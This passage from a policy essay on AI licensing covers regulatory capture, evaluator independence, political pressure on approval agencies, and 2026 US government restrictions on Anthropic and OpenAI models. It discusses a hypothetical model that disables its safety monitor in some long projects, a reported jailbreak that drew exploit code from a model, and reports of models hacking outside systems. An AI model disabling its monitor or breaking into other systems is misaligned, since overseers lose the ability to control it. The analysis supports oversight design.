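| Direct advocacy | 13 | Marlow's executives meet the agency's leaders far more often than critics do |
| Influence on academics | 10 | The agency's outside experts depend on Marlow for computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Marlow's summary leaves out the projects that went badly |
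| Status | 7 | Reviewers hesitate to contradict famous engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Reporters blame the agency for a delay, using Marlow's figures |

The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel of influence, not how much it affects policy. Experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff mattered at the time, but several expected it to grow once rules existed. One reasoned that employers would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

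Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, ranging from shaping public narratives to contentious readings of copyright and labor law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these instances show that companies are trying to influence policy, but calling any of them capture would require evidence that policy changed as a result.

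### The charge against Anthropic

In 2026 the accusation of capture centered on Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside the company as chilly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already criticized Amodei's September plan. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the industry would end up regulating itself. Karpf wants the government to enforce stricter rules, whereas Sacks objects to the proposed regulation. Karpf fears what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, while opponents of regulation usually make Stigler's charge that incumbents want to keep out competitors.

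Anthropic had already answered a similar charge from Sacks in October 2025. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's SB 53. In his November essay he wrote that Anthropic's founders had hoped to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just their own.

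Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's motives, but they can test them against the rules it proposes. Those rules should bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its rivals if they are meant to reduce risk, and less tightly if they are meant to hold competitors back.

The coverage thresholds in Anthropic's June framework pass this test fairly well. They exempt small companies, and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers many Anthropic models that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss. Under the framework, the agency would also hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them, and any developer could challenge its decisions in court.

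The same rules can cost companies different amounts. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, and Marlow already spends that much on them while a rival spends $5 million, the law costs Marlow nothing extra and its rival $15 million. Karpf says Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected large companies to try this. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft also strongly favors companies that keep their weights secret over those that plan to publish them. Anthropic would probably gain some advantage over competitors that do less. That alone does not make the rules bad, since the public may benefit when careless companies have to match a careful one.

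The test also can't detect a law that is too weak on every developer. One option in Anthropic's framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. A law with that limit would apply equally to all developers, but it would hardly constrain them if the outside evaluators were timid. Karpf's criticism is stronger than Sacks's on this point.

The accusation is still a prediction, because Congress has not adopted the proposals. Negotiations over a bill would provide better evidence if Anthropic had to decide whether to support amendments that would burden it more than its rivals, such as requiring companies to get approval before using their best models internally.

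### Keeping evaluators and officials independent

When companies choose and pay their own evaluators, they can look for lenient ones. Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that no single developer can threaten their income.

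There is good evidence for combining three measures: assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool and remeasuring a sample of their readings. In Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this combination at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The 2013 study can't separate the measures' effects, and the remeasuring may have been essential. An AI agency could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, but it has no instrument that measures misalignment as directly as a probe measures smoke.

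Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. If only four organizations can assess a model like M4 and three have recently worked for Marlow, choosing at random does little to ensure an independent evaluation.

Pooled funding does not stop evaluators from wanting jobs at the company. Karpf cites Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to eventually apply for them. Paying the 48 specialists in the earlier staffing estimate $400,000 each would cost about $19 million a year, compared with about $4 million at a fifth of that salary. The difference is trivial for the industry but substantial for an agency with a $100 million budget.

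Cooling-off periods, which bar people from joining a developer for some time after they evaluate it, address the same problem more directly. But the field is small, and a researcher may never join the agency if it means staying out of frontier companies for two years afterwards, so the agency would probably have to pay people during the wait. Birhane and colleagues also call for binding rules on contact between government and industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

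In-house expertise is an agency's best protection against ignorance, because its own testers are more likely to notice when a summary leaves something out. Anthropic's framework says that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones. But at the FAA, managers could still overrule specialists who spotted problems.

Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would make that harder. If its leaders approved M4 against their own testers' advice, the law could make them publish that advice and explain why they rejected it, leaving out only trade secrets and dangerous details. Outsiders would then have some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require. They would still have to judge it case by case because, according to an essay in ProMarket, there is no accepted measure of capture and few people are qualified to apply one without bias.

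## Political pressure on the approval decision

Political leaders, as well as companies, may pressure an approval agency. A president might want M4 approved before an election, or blocked because Marlow's chief executive has criticized the government. Cooling-off periods and pooled funding for evaluators do not protect the agency from orders by its superiors.

### A malaria drug and a nuclear commissioner

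In March 2020 President Trump repeatedly promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Nearly all the evidence that it helped came from laboratory work and small, poorly controlled studies. On March 28 the FDA issued an emergency authorization that let doctors give hospitalized patients doses from the national stockpile when a clinical trial was not feasible. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a drug without substantial evidence that it works, as long as it is reasonable to believe that the drug may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

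Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that develops and buys emergency medicines, lost that job in April and filed a whistleblower complaint. He said political appointees had pressed for much wider access to the drug. The health department disputed his account, and the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, denied that the president had pressured him. In June a large British trial found no benefit. In its final figures, 27% of the patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA withdrew the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. A House subcommittee reported in 2022 that White House advisers had unsuccessfully urged the agency to restore it after the withdrawal.

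It is hard to say whether pressure changed the FDA's first decision, because the emergency standard was so low that an agency under no pressure might have made the same one. The FDA later reversed the decision, against the president's known wishes, once it could cite a large trial. An agency that approved M4 under pressure would need similarly strong evidence to reverse the approval, and it could not recover any copies stolen by then.

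The pressure on the NRC was more open. In the May 2025 executive order that set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, President Trump also told the commission to reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation and to take into account the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. The next month he removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. By statute, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

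An elected president may reasonably think that a six-year review like NuScale's is too long, and the public can debate an order that changes the rules for every applicant. The effect of removing a commissioner is harder to see, because the remaining commissioners may think of their own jobs when they vote on a particular reactor.

In March 2025 the president had also fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, because their service did not fit his priorities. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from being fired for such reasons.

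The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably extends to other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases against private parties or sue them. An agency that licensed AI developers would probably do all three. The same day, the Court left Federal Reserve governors' removal protection in place because of the central bank's distinct history. The Court did not settle whether a president can directly fire lower officials, such as the head of a testing division.

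### The May draft and the June order

In 2026, the White House ran the US government's reviews of frontier models directly rather than through a commission. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the administration prepared an order on how to handle such models. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

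Accounts of the abandoned draft differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says it proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. BGR, which compared the draft with the signed order, describes the government's preview as voluntary and says the main change was cutting it from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as covered. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The public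 may wait longer, since the 30 days come before this first limited release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance requirement. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws. A further clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a company could not rely on the order to sue if officials kept its model for 60 days.

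### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. On June 12 the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

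Anthropic, a party to the dispute, is the main source for what the directive contained. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had told it only verbally about a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

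An official gave Axios a second explanation, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus. Anthropic could do something about a jailbreak, but it could not meet this condition itself.

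Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic says it committed to give government testers earlier access, support them with staff and computing power, and warn promptly of serious jailbreaks.

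Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This use of "alignment" differs from the sense in which a model does what its developers intend.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during those talks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and reported that Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

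OpenAI confirmed part of this the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. It objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and other users. The company did not mention officials approving individual customers. On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

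Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The June order refers only to collaborating with developers to select partners.

Officials presented the framework required by the order to several companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The government had still not released the text in mid-October, when Conner asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing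 models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose access to models it would otherwise test.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers only vaguely to future laws. The president called the accord "morally binding".

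The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some in December. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. If an auditor found that M4 disables its monitor, Marlow would still decide whether to release the model.

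### License, cooperation or emergency measure

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, agrees and considers the informal version worse than a formal license, because a formal regime would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Transformer, a publication about AI, says licensing might be necessary but calls this form arbitrary.

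OpenAI describes its limited launch as part of its continuing engagement with the government. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials intervened because of the model's hacking ability, and denied that the government was becoming more heavy-handed in general. The source also said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the controls on Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

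Axios reported that Anthropic declined a government request to pause, and that the government forced its models offline three days after launch. By late June, a developer with a similarly capable model had seen a competitor lose its main product and had good reason to act as if it needed permission, although no statute required it.

Others defended the June controls as a response to a security fault. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to make the same underlying model safe enough for the public. A report that someone had bypassed those safeguards was therefore serious. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually be believed. Even the Center for American Progress acknowledges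 that the action may have been legitimate.

A short suspension is easy to defend if officials have a working jailbreak and do not yet know how bad it is. The case for keeping the models offline for 18 days is weaker. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from older models, which the government left on the market. Anthropic also reported that the government's testers at CAISI had found the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

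Some observers saw the controls as punishment of Anthropic. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this view, because it held back a rival's model on similar grounds. But OpenAI received only a request, not an order like Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference came from Anthropic's refusal to pause and how much from the earlier dispute.

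### A review that tests for hacking

Basu reported that the September accord followed a run of AI safety failures and that OpenAI's models had already hacked outside systems. But the accord left the companies to police themselves. The June order and the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 dealt with misuse rather than misalignment. The order's benchmarks measure cyber capability, and the fault in Fable 5 let users get help that the safeguards should have blocked. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in the order from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

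Suppose M4 is mediocre at hacking. It would score below the classified threshold, and the government would have no reason under the order to examine it, even though it disables its monitor in 2% of long projects. If M4 hacked well, officials could have access to it for up to 30 days, enough to run many week-long projects in parallel. They might notice the problem, but they would not have to look for it, because the benchmark measures hacking skill.

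Hacking skill makes misalignment more dangerous because a model that can break into other computers is harder to contain. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to select some of the models that need closer review. The review would also have to test how those models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to refuse

Political pressure pushed the FDA and the NRC toward approval, while the government wanted to hold back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The earlier example of 10,000 models shows what each kind of pressure would do. In that example, a flagged model has a 10.9% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one has a 0.9% chance.

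A president who wants quick releases might push the agency's approval threshold above 10.9%, while one who fears blame for a disaster might push it below 0.9%. A president who rewards friends and punishes critics might raise the threshold for some companies and lower it for others. In the last row of the table, half of the models come from favored developers and half from disfavored ones.

| The agency's approval threshold | Dangerous releases, as a share of all models | Safe models blocked |
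|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone | 0.8% | 10% |
| Above 10.9% for everyone | 2% | 0% |
| Below 0.9% for everyone | 0% | 100% |
| Above 10.9% for favored developers, below 0.9% for the rest | 1% | 50% |

Under favoritism, the agency approves more of the dangerous models than the steady 5% agency does and blocks five times as many safe ones, because its decisions no longer depend on the test. Developers might also conclude that a good relationship with the president would help them more than another round of testing.

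Unpredictable decisions do harm even when each can be defended. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that if the government can restrict leading American models with little notice, customers abroad will plan around that uncertainty. Some could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American agency reviews before release.

### Criteria, deadlines and reasons

Published criteria would make favoritism easier to detect if they were specific, because outsiders could compare similar models that received different decisions. The FDA's standard for emergency use was public, but the phrase "may be effective" could have justified almost any decision about hydroxychloroquine.

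After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a more precise standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same. Companies should not write the only standard for judging their own products, but a government could adapt this one. No comparable scale exists for misalignment, so the criteria for M4 would have to name specific tests and failure rates.

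Fixed deadlines protect a developer from officials who never answer. OpenAI got clearance for GPT-5.6 in twelve days, but it had no guarantee of a quick answer when it started. However, if a model may go on sale when the deadline passes, a president who wants it approved can leave the agency too short of staff to finish its review in time. Congress could prevent this by keeping the model out of use after a missed deadline until a judge rules, and giving the developer a prompt court hearing.

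A duty to give written reasons would have required the government to state in June whether the problem was the jailbreak or its own unprepared systems. Anthropic could have then answered the actual objection. The duty should cover approvals as well as refusals. If the White House told the agency to approve M4 against its testers' advice, the file should contain that instruction and the name of the official who gave it.

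### Review by a court

Export control rules already cover cases where officials object that their reasons are secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) lets the government give classified evidence to a reviewing judge without showing it to the other side. An AI law could do the same, though a judge who hears only the government's account is more likely to accept it.

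Export controls are a poor model for court review. The export control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Moloney (2025) found that when the bureau that administers export controls puts foreign companies on its restricted list, its decisions often lack transparency, involve long delays and face little judicial review. A licensing statute could instead guarantee every refused applicant a full hearing, which might also help the law survive a free speech challenge.

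Even so, a court might act too late. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, which is less time than a lawsuit usually takes. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed a long fight with the government. A company in that position may prefer to negotiate even if it would win in court.

Courts can also correct a wrongful refusal much more easily than a wrongful approval. Marlow can sue if the agency rejects M4, but a member of the public who fears M4 usually can't sue over its approval, because federal courts require a concrete personal injury. Congress could partly fill this gap by having its own auditors, whom the president does not control, examine every approval that went against the testers' advice.

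Anthropic's option of barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk would likewise make arbitrary refusals harder, but it would do nothing to stop a president from pressing the agency to ignore a warning.

### An independent agency after *Slaughter*

The traditional remedy for political pressure is a commission whose members the president cannot fire at will. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot create one to license AI. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile when administrations change. A developer's model could meet the standard under one president, and its next model, with the same test results, could fail under the next president.

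Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajorities and quorums, which require a minimum number of members to be present. Suppose an AI board has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to approve a model. The president's allies would need at least one vote from the other side to approve a model, but any two members could block it. If the board instead needed four votes to refuse a model, any two members could force its approval.

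Neither rule protects against pressure in both directions, so Congress would have to decide whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals worry it more. For models that could do irreversible damage, it should probably make approval harder than refusal. The president could also fire the two opposing members and leave their seats empty. If approval takes four votes, the remaining three members couldn't approve any models, and developers would soon demand new appointments. The industry would have little reason to complain if refusal takes four votes, because the three members couldn't block any models.

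### Who should set the threshold

Complete independence would have drawbacks even if the Constitution allowed it. An approval threshold depends partly on how society weighs a model's benefits against the harm it might do, and no test of M4 can settle that. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to voters. Voters who think an agency is too cautious about medical research, or too lenient about models that evade monitoring, should have some way to change its policy. An agency protected from political pressure may also drift toward the views of the industry it oversees.

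The opposite danger is that one person controls every release. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House using secrecy to give one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election while denying it to the other, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without the protection the Court removed. For the same reason, lawmakers may hesitate to create a strong AI license. The Center for American Progress would give the president only a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly congressional override.

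Congress and the president could instead decide, in public and for all developers at once, how much risk is acceptable and which tests a model must pass, and leave the agency's staff to judge whether individual models such as M4 pass. Under this division, the president was entitled to ask the NRC for faster decisions on all reactors, within the limits of the law, but an unexplained order against one company's models would be improper. A president could still appoint an agency head who was eager to approve M4 without being told to. The Senate could refuse to confirm the nominee, but it might want M4 released too.
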